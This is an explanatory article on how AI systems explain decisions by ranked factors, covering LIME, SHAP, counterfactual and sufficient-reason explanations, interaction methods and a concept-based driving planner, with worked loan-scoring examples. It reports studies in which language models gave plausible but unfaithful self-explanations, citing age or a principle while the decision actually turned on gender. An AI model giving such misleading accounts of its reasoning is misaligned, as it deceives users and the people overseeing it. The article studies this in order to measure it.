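# Can AI systems explain their decisions by listing the main factors, and how reliable are such explanations?

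## What does it mean to explain a decision by its main factors?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's decisions. The most familiar kind of explanation is a short list of the factors that counted most in a decision, such as refusing a loan or suggesting a diagnosis, usually in order of weight. A factor is an input to the system, or a concept present in the input, that may have influenced the decision.

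*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what such a list has to get right. A language model assesses two patients for heart disease. Their descriptions differ only in age, and the model gives different answers. Unless the answers vary by chance, age made the difference. An explanation that mentions chest pain and cholesterol but not age has therefore failed, even if it is medically sound.

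### Why nobody can simply look up the reasons

We have to infer this from a pair of patients, even though the model's owner can inspect every step of its computation, because no programmer writes a rule about age. A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them or, for a language model, an enormous quantity of text. Whatever the model does with age is spread across the parameters, which also serve many other purposes. A language model can have hundreds of billions of them. An engineer could print out every multiplication behind one diagnosis, but a doctor would find nothing in the printout that looked like a reason.

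So researchers mostly work from the model's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that observable influence has to be used as a proxy because the influences inside the model are hidden. If two inputs differ in one controlled respect and the output changes, that difference caused the change, even if everything else that drove the answer remains unknown. The altered input is called a counterfactual.

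A ranked list of factors can come from a separate method or from the model itself. Post-hoc methods are applied after the model is built, and they typically alter its inputs and record how the output changes. They give each factor a number for its share in the decision, called an attribution, and rank the factors by these numbers. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which averages what a factor adds to the output across many combinations of the other factors. A language model can also list the factors in words when a user asks why it answered as it did, which is called a self-explanation. Neither approach guarantees that the list matches the model's computation.

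### One decision or a general policy

A customer whose bank has refused her credit wants to know why she was refused, while an engineer checking the bank's model for bugs wants to know how it behaves across all applicants. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) treats these as separate problems, local and global, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, note that banking regulators often require models that people can understand as a whole, but that such a model does not necessarily make each decision explainable.

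Self-explanations tend to blur the difference between explaining one decision and describing a general policy, because a natural way to justify one choice is to cite a principle. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, which showed that it did not follow this principle as a general policy.

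### Four meanings of "most influential"

Age belonged in the heart-disease explanation because changing it flipped the decision. Most people probably have this kind of factor in mind when they ask for the reason. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) requires stated reasons to work this way in systems that match patients to clinical trials. If a patient is ineligible because the trial takes only stage IV cancers, progression to stage IV should make the patient eligible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend the idea to sets of factors. A set explains a decision if changing all of its factors changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. One decision can have several such explanations. For example, a bank's system might flag a card payment because it was made abroad and in a casino. If changing either fact alone would have cleared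 the payment, each fact is a full explanation.

Many systems compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. A factor can be influential in the sense that it adds most to the score, but the amount it adds does not by itself show whether losing it would change the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy model that adds 0.4 for one factor and 0.1 for each of two others, and answers yes from 0.5 upwards. When the large factor and one small one are present, the large factor contributes four times as much, but the total is exactly 0.5, so losing either turns yes into no. If the other small factor is also present, the total is 0.6, and losing one small factor no longer changes the answer, while losing the large one still does. In a starker example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues,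 the factor with the largest attribution (10, against 6 for each of two others) cannot affect the decision at all, because it adds points only when one of the others is present and the score has therefore already reached the threshold.

A factor may also matter as part of a set that suffices for the decision, meaning that the outcome stays the same when those few factors are fixed and everything else varies. In the toy model, the large factor and one small one suffice together, but no factor suffices alone. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) lists names researchers have given such sets, including sufficient reasons, abductive explanations, and anchors, which guarantee the outcome only with high probability.

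In the fourth meaning, which is about policy, the main factor is the one with the largest weight over many cases. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of carrying a lighter. This may be an important factor across a population because it is correlated with smoking, but it pushes the prediction towards a mistake for someone who carries a lighter and does not smoke.

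### How far the meanings disagree

Computing attributions for the decision itself, rather than for the score, might fix the problems with the score-based meaning. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried this on three small decision rules. In each case, factors A, B and C are all present and the decision is yes.

| The rule gives yes when | Attributions for A, B, C | What flips the decision |
|---|---|---|
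| A or B is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing A and B together |
| A and B are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing A alone, or B alone |
| only A, only B, or all three are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing any one of the three |

The attributions are the same for every rule, so a reader could not tell from them whether one change or two would be needed to flip the decision. Under the last rule, C scores zero because its effects in different combinations cancel out in the average. A reader would therefore dismiss C, even though it can flip the decision as easily as A or B.

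In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a similar criticism based on sufficiency. Their example has four yes-or-no factors, and the output is 1 only when factor 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. With all four absent, the output is 0. The absence of factors 2, 3 and 4 guarantees that output whether or not factor 1 is present, so factor 1 is irrelevant in their sense. Yet factor 1 has the largest Shapley value (the quantity that SHAP approximates), at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations.

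That seems too strong. This model outputs 1 only when factor 1 is absent, so its absence does raise the average output, and the Shapley value correctly measures an average effect. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) shows that this effect is how much a factor adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of the others. Few people who receive an explanation want to know that. The conflict is not rare either. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no factors, and in 62% of them an irrelevant factor outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens for only about 10% of individual inputs, and an irrelevant factor ranks first for fewer than 1 in 500.

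The same split appears in real data. In a German credit dataset with 20 factors, Mothilal and colleagues compared LIME's ranking with one based on how often each factor changes when a program searches for counterfactuals that reverse the decision. LIME ranked the applicant's number of existing credits and number of dependants 13th and 18th, while the counterfactual ranking had those two at the top in 98% of test cases. For a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 factors, the counterfactual method ranked triage information high, LIME the patient's chief complaint and SHAP demographics. Some of this disagreement arises because the search is set to look for varied counterfactuals, which brings in minor factors. The rankings agreed better without that setting. Even so, an analyst who saw only one of the three lists would get a very different idea of the hospital's model depending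 on which list it was.

The person asking has to choose which meaning applies. Watson and colleagues observe that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it fell below a cut-off such as 700. A list of the largest contributions to the score explains its exact value, so it doesn't answer her question even if every number on it is right.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

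An explanation can be good in one way and bad in another. The standard account, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. More recent work, such as Sun's doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds usefulness, or utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader achieve some goal, such as knowing when to rely on the system.

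*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either round mentioned gender. A faithful explanation would have named it, and most readers would have thought it a terrible reason. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, such as when a judge reads a model's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning.

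Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. The system highlights the words that supposedly drove each answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the punctuation unconvincing and reject those answers, so they make better decisions even though none of the highlights show what drove the answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The imaginary system only partly contradicts them, because it helps users decide whether to accept an answer but would be useless to anyone trying to work out what to change.

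Faithful explanations can be useless too. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack and explains that it would not have warned him if he were not male. The explanation may be true, but he can't act on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that other faithful explanations are too technical for the people who need them.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

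People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. The tests in use when Jacovi and Goldberg wrote relied on three assumptions: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and some parts of the input matter more than others, with each part contributing independently.

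Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and they are questionable. Independence already fails in the toy example where one factor adds points only when another is present. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all three. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, a missing comma can change the output, and a model may go on labelling a review positive or negative after the experimenter has deleted every word expressing sentiment. They acknowledge that this last result can also count in favour of the deletion test, because if an explanation credits certain words and deleting them changes nothing, the test has arguably exposed a false explanation.

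Jacovi and Goldberg worried that researchers were using such tests to sort methods into faithful and unfaithful, and kept finding them unfaithful. They thought this would always happen, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. The two must therefore differ for some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for the next.

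Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly each concept affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite that concept. Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Both measures treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Matton and colleagues calculate theirs both for a whole dataset and for individual questions. The overall figure can help a buyer choose between models, but a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the figure for that question.

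## When can a short list of factors capture a complex decision?

A short list of factors is a form of lossy compression, since it keeps some of the information behind a decision and discards the rest. One way to measure the loss is to give an observer only the listed factors for each case and see what share of the decisions they predict correctly. That share is the list's fidelity. The observer may first study as many past decisions as they like, so that wrong predictions come from gaps in the list rather than inexperience.

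### Ten factors

Suppose a system adds up ten factors, each of which pushes the score up or down by a fixed amount, and answers yes if the total is positive. If each factor counts half as much as the one before it, the first three carry about 88% of the total weight. If all ten count equally, any three carry 30%.

Fidelity can be much higher than these shares suggest. In the halving system, the first factor outweighs the other nine together (1 against 0.998), so an observer who knows only that factor can predict every decision. In the equal system, an observer who knows three factors does best by predicting the decision that most of them favor. If the factors vary independently and a coin toss settles ties, this prediction is right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Which three factors to list is also arbitrary, since all 120 possible lists would do equally well.

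Fidelity can also look high when a list is of little use, so a fidelity figure means little until one knows how well a person would predict without the list. Suppose the halving system now awards points only for factors that are present and says yes at 1.875 points or more, which requires all four of the heaviest factors. If each factor is present half the time, 1 applicant in 16 succeeds, and an observer who always predicts no is right 94% of the time. The top three factors still carry 88% of the weight, but knowing them doesn't improve the observer's accuracy. Applicants who lack even one of the three are certain to fail, as the observer already predicted, and those who have all three have an even chance, so predicting yes for them is no more accurate than predicting no.

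### What defeats a list

All of these systems simply add. Suppose instead that a system answers yes when exactly one of two factors is present, a rule known as exclusive-or. Adding factor A turns no into yes when B is absent, and yes into no when B is present, so A's average effect is zero. The same is true of B. An observer who knows one factor can only guess, while an observer who knows both is always right. A list ranked by average effect would leave out the only two factors that matter. (A list based on counterfactuals would do better, because in any single case changing either factor flips the answer.)

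Factors interact when they work in combination like this, which is common in ordinary language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", though neither word is positive by itself.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a case in which such a list was misleading. They gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem (the dilemma about diverting a runaway tram) in which one answer was clearly correct. The model gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP ranked individual occurrences of the word "trolley" as the main causes of the mistake, but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. The failures almost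 disappeared when the researchers replaced two occurrences of "trolley" along with "pulling" and "lever".

Correlated factors make a model's decisions easier to predict from a short list, but they also make it harder to rank the factors by importance. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together in all of a lender's records. One model uses only income, another uses only savings, and a third weights them equally. If all three make the same decision about every past applicant, a list that names only income has the same fidelity for each of them, even though one model ignores income. A list can therefore have high fidelity without being faithful to the model, and the error would show only when someone with a high income and no savings applied.

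When two factors contribute almost equally, such as 0.31 and 0.30, a slight change in the case can swap their order in the list. A reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell how close they were.

Some factors have no name in any human language. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make an image classifier assign them to the wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new classifier only on these photographs. The new classifier identified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance, so it must have learned patterns that distinguish cats from dogs but that people don't perceive. A list in words could include such patterns only under a vague heading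 such as "texture".

### Reasons that guarantee the decision

Interactions cause less trouble for sufficient reasons, which are sets of factors meant to guarantee the outcome rather than rankings of factors. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, also require that the set contain no unnecessary factors, and call such a set a prime-implicant explanation. If *f* is the model and *x* the case, a set *S* qualifies when *f(z) = f(x)* for every input *z* that agrees with *x* on *S*, and no smaller set inside *S* has this property.

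In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a decision with an "anchor", a set of factors that only has to keep the decision the same for a chosen share of similar inputs, such as 95%. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad" together, so the explanation keeps interacting words together. Ribeiro and colleagues also report how many inputs each anchor covers, because an anchor that fits only one case is of little use for predicting others.

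The length of a sufficient reason depends on the model. In the original halving system, the first factor is enough in every case. In the equal system, if all ten factors favour yes, any six of them guarantee it, so there are 210 equally short reasons. If the exclusive-or rule is extended to ten factors, so that the answer is yes when an odd number are present, every sufficient reason contains all ten. Sufficient reasons also tend to be longer than a reader needs, because they must guarantee the answer even for combinations that never occur, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage.

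Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard because a program has to search through the possible sets of factors and, for each set, check every way of filling in the remaining factors. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are 15,504 sets of five, and each leaves 32,768 ways to fill in the other 15. A naive search could run the model 508 million times before ruling out a reason of that length. Better algorithms are often much faster, but Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that there are limits. The problem is easy for a model that compares one weighted sum with a threshold, because a program can add the factors that push hardest towards the decision until the rest cannot reverse it. For decision trees, which people usually consider readable, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly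 unless P = NP. It is harder still for neural networks.

### Evidence that many decisions do compress

These are worst cases, and real decisions often behave much more like a simple sum. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this point in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one study that Dawes reviews, judges predicted the grades of first-year graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Their predictions correlated at 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the ten measures with equal weights gave 0.60, and even random weights with the right signs gave 0.51. A weighted sum fitted to the judges' predictions reached 0.50, so it predicted the grades better than the judges it imitated. Dawes attributes this to the formula keeping the judges' policy and removing their inconsistency.

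This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to summarise decisions with a few weights. But if random weights predict nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, good predictions are weak evidence that a list has its factors in the right order. The weights mattered so little partly because Dawes's measures were correlated with one another.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the factors vary independently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used by the freelance marketplace they studied. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of the attributes, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini rated the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the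 variation in the scores (an R² of 0.90). A random forest, which can also represent interactions between attributes, reached only 0.93.

The resulting list is short and fairly sensible. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and having the wrong technical skills lowered it by 0.7. Asking for a daily rate different from the client's lowered it by between 0.3 and 0.6 points, whether the rate was too high or too low. An explanation that merely named "daily rate" as a factor would make most candidates think they had asked for too much.

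The average effect of a female or Arabic-sounding name was close to zero, but the names changed how much other factors counted. The penalty for having no reputation was about 6% larger for men with Arabic names, and the penalty for inexperience was about 3% smaller. Differences of this size hardly affect an R² of 0.90, so a list of factors can reproduce the scores very well and still omit the information that would matter most in a discrimination case. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic characteristics gained weight.

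Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, studied choices with no right answer. They had language models choose between two hotel rooms in 240 pairs, where the rooms differed in seven attributes, including price, view, floor and cancellation terms. They then fitted a standard economic model of choice, in which each attribute has a fixed weight. Its fit, on a scale where 0 means no better than ignoring the attributes, was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Four smaller models gave unusable results. These models tended to pick whichever room came first, and some of their fitted weights implied a preference for higher prices.

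Larger models thus seem to have more consistent policies, at least in this setting, but the policies depend heavily on the prompt. A list of weights that summarises one set of choices almost perfectly may therefore be badly wrong about the next set. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so a list containing only price had perfect fidelity. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, the same model's choices implied a willingness to pay HK$92,562 a night for access to the hotel club, up from HK$849 without any description of the user. The wording of an attribute also mattered: after the researchers cut a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of the club implied by Llama's choices fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

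### Sparse interactions in language models

In the hiring and hotel studies, the researchers invented a well-defined set of attributes. An ordinary document gives a language model hundreds of words, any of which might interact. A set of 100 words contains more than 75 million possible groups of five. SPEX, a method developed by Kang and colleagues, can search such inputs because it assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words.

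SPEX hides different subsets of the input's words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a surrogate model, a simpler function that imitates the original around that one input. The surrogate is a sum of terms, each belonging to a group of words. Each term is a kind of exclusive-or, because its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in its group are hidden. SPEX chooses the subsets using error-correcting codes, which engineers designed to recover messages from noisy channels, to find the large terms without testing every group.

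*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also found that when a group of words was important, the groups formed by leaving out one of its words were usually important too. This held more than 80% of the time in samples from two tasks. The method exploits this pattern by fitting decision trees to the model's responses and then reading the interactions off the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX, which can require 20,000 runs for an input of 100 words.

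Both papers hide random parts of the input and measure how much of the resulting variation in the model's output the surrogate predicts. They call this faithfulness, but it is closer to fidelity as defined above, expressed as a score instead of a yes or no. ProxySPEX did roughly 15% to 25% better than a method that gives each word or sentence a single weight. The single-weight method stopped improving as it received more data, which suggests that it did worse because it leaves out interactions.

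The surrogates contain far fewer terms than there are possible interactions, but they are not short lists. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep their surrogate faithful to the model on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. That is too many for a customer to read, and many of them concern combinations of words. The results also may not carry over to today's largest systems, since most of these experiments used small models, the biggest with 8 billion parameters.

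It is also unclear how well the interactions match what people would consider a reason. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and reported good agreement between the sentences it picked out and those that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators only listed sentences, while SPEX produces logical combinations. Agreement about which sentences matter does not show that people and the model combine them in the same way.

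### Rudin's case against approximate explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that predicting 90% of what a model does from a few factors is not good enough for a bank or a court. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Anything simpler must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the person receiving it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

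Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can follow from start to finish. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret, to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin presents a three-rule model that is about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check every step and immediately see that the predictions depend heavily on age and sex.

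Rudin's dilemma applies most strongly to surrogates that stand in for a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher", can be short and exactly true without reproducing the bank's model. Sufficient reasons are also exact, when a program can find them. Rudin's other objection, that explanations often give too little detail to show what a model is doing, still applies, because a true statement about income may leave out an equally true one about postcode.

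Other critics doubt that readable models are always available. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a weighted sum with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree may be no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful, well-defined factors. Nobody has written a list of rules that can converse or summarise a contract as well as a language model.

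Rudin seems to be right about decisions that do rest on such tables, and the hiring study is a good example. If a weighted sum reproduces nearly all of Gemini's scoring, the marketplace could consider using the sum itself, publishing the weights and leaving out the names. It would still need to extract the attributes from real profiles, which are less orderly than the invented ones, and this may be the step where a language model is hardest to replace.

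### A driving system built around named concepts

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, is a compromise that keeps the neural network but forces its decisions through named concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which was developed at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The researchers insert a layer into the car's planner, the network that decides where to drive. The layer converts the planner's internal summary of the scene into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage of the planner uses those scores to choose a path, and a screen shows them to the driver. The researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps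 humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading self-driving algorithms.

On a test track, the display corrected some natural mistakes about why the car stopped. Tomov describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, as it should, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that investigators later established that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental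 planner did not take cyclists as an input, and a backup braking system had stopped the car.

The Rundown reports two online studies with similar results. One had 9 Motional experts and 30 other people, and the other had 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events.

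CW-Net guarantees that its concept scores feed into the decision, which no explanation computed afterwards can guarantee, but it does not guarantee that the concepts' names are accurate. According to The Rundown, the paper's own validation results include errors in classifying concepts. In the case of the imaginary vehicle near the cone, the concept did influence the braking, but its name did not describe what was on the road. The network that produces the scores also remains as opaque as before, so a driver can learn that "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car brake without learning why the planner registered a stopped vehicle.

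## How do outside methods rank the factors behind a decision?

Few systems have a layer of named concepts like CW-Net's. For most models, a ranked list of factors has to come from a post-hoc method such as occlusion, LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. These methods can produce different rankings even for a model simple enough to write on one line.

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant's risk from three yes-or-no factors: a missed payment (M), high debt (D) and a short credit history (H). Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

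2M + D + 3DH

The last term adds three points when high debt and a short history occur together. The lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. One applicant has all three factors and scores 6, while someone with a clean record scores 0. These are all the possible scores:

| Factors present | none | M | D | H | M, D | M, H | D, H | M, D, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

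### Changing one factor at a time

Occlusion removes one factor, leaves the others alone and records how far the score falls. If v(S) is the score when only the factors in the set S are present, and N is the set of all the applicant's factors, the attribution of factor i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's score from 6 to 4. Removing the high debt lowers it to 2, because the joint term disappears too. Removing the short history lowers it to 3. The attributions are therefore 4 for D, 3 for H and 2 for M.

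An analyst could just as well start from the clean record and add one factor at a time. The missed payment adds 2 points, high debt adds 1 and the short history adds nothing, so the ranking is M, D, H. Neither set of numbers adds up to the applicant's 6 points. Removing factors gives 9 because the three joint points count toward both debt and history, while adding factors to a clean record gives 3 because the joint points count toward neither.

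Occlusion takes its name from image recognition. For *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers covered parts of photographs with a grey square and observed how a classifier's output changed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the same with text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a review that praised a film as the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer.

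The method takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the model for each factor, plus one for the original input. It fails when factors are redundant. If either of two factors alone would be enough to produce an output, removing one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many factors at once and works out their separate effects statistically. It makes altered copies of the input by removing random sets of factors, and runs the model on each copy. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, and then fits a weighted sum of the factors to the model's outputs. The weights in that sum are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

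Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the copy's closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) to exp(−distance²/σ²), so a small σ makes the weight fall quickly with distance. Their penalty simply forbids more than K factors. The program picks K factors with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those it has kept.

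The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If all eight count equally, the best fit is

−0.75 + 2M + 2.5D + 1.5H

which ranks D, M, H. A simple sum cannot reproduce the joint term, and this one is wrong by 0.75 points for each of the eight profiles.

Closeness weights change the ranking. If a copy's weight halves with each factor removed, the attributions are 3 for D and 2 each for M and H. If the weight falls faster than that, the short history (H) ranks above the missed payment (M), and in the extreme case the fit gives the same numbers as occlusion. The second reason on the applicant's list therefore depends on the setting σ, which she will probably never be told about.

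For text, the factors are usually words, and LIME deletes them. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

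The computing time depends on the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took less than three seconds on a laptop for a large random forest and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. The factors also have to suit the model. LIME divides photographs into patches, but no set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because that label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

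### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's closeness weights are a rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed replacing them with weights derived from the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its players according to what each contributes. Here the players are factors and the earnings are points on the score.

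Imagine turning the clean record into the applicant's record by adding her factors one at a time. Each factor gets credit for the points it adds when it joins. Because this depends on which factors have already joined, the Shapley value averages over every possible order. Three factors have six orders:

| Order of joining | M adds | D adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, H | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| M, H, D | 2 | 4 | 0 |
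| D, M, H | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D, H, M | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| H, M, D | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| H, D, M | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2.5** | **1.5** |

High debt adds 1 point when it joins before the short history and 4 when it joins after. Each happens in half the orders, so the average is 2.5. The general formula for n factors is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain factor i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S join before i.

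The main argument for this average is that it is the only division with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, here 2 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 6.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that always contribute the same amount get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a factor that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a lender adds the scores of two models together, the attributions add together too.

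Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that occlusion has every one of these properties except efficiency.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of conditions. It includes consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They also argued that symmetry follows from their other conditions, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that it does not. A method that always adds factors in the same order, instead of averaging over all orders, meets the other conditions but violates symmetry. For a model that multiplies three factors together, it gives all the credit to the last factor added.

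Exact Shapley values are expensive, because the model has to score every combination of factors. Twenty factors have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion. One shortcut is to sample some of the orders, each of which takes about n runs. Another is Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME, which replaces the closeness weights with

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

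where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the clean record and for the applicant herself, so the fit has to match both exactly. With these weights, the regression gives the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP usually fits a sample of the combinations, so its answers are approximate. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP exploits the structure of the trees and avoids the exponential cost.

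Sampling matters more for text because text has many factors. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the scores for individual words vary with the random seed and stabilize only after more than 2,000 altered copies. The paper's alternative, which needs less computation, is to compute the scores once for a set of examples and train a second model to predict them for new texts.

### What an absent factor becomes

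Most models cannot run if a value such as the debt is missing, so the method has to fill one in. It takes the values of absent factors from an input called the baseline, which in the calculation above was the clean record. Other baselines give different rankings. If the baseline is someone with high debt but no other problem, the applicant's attributions are 3 for H, 2 for M and 0 for D. If the baseline is someone whose only problem is a short history, they are 4 for D, 2 for M and 0 for H.

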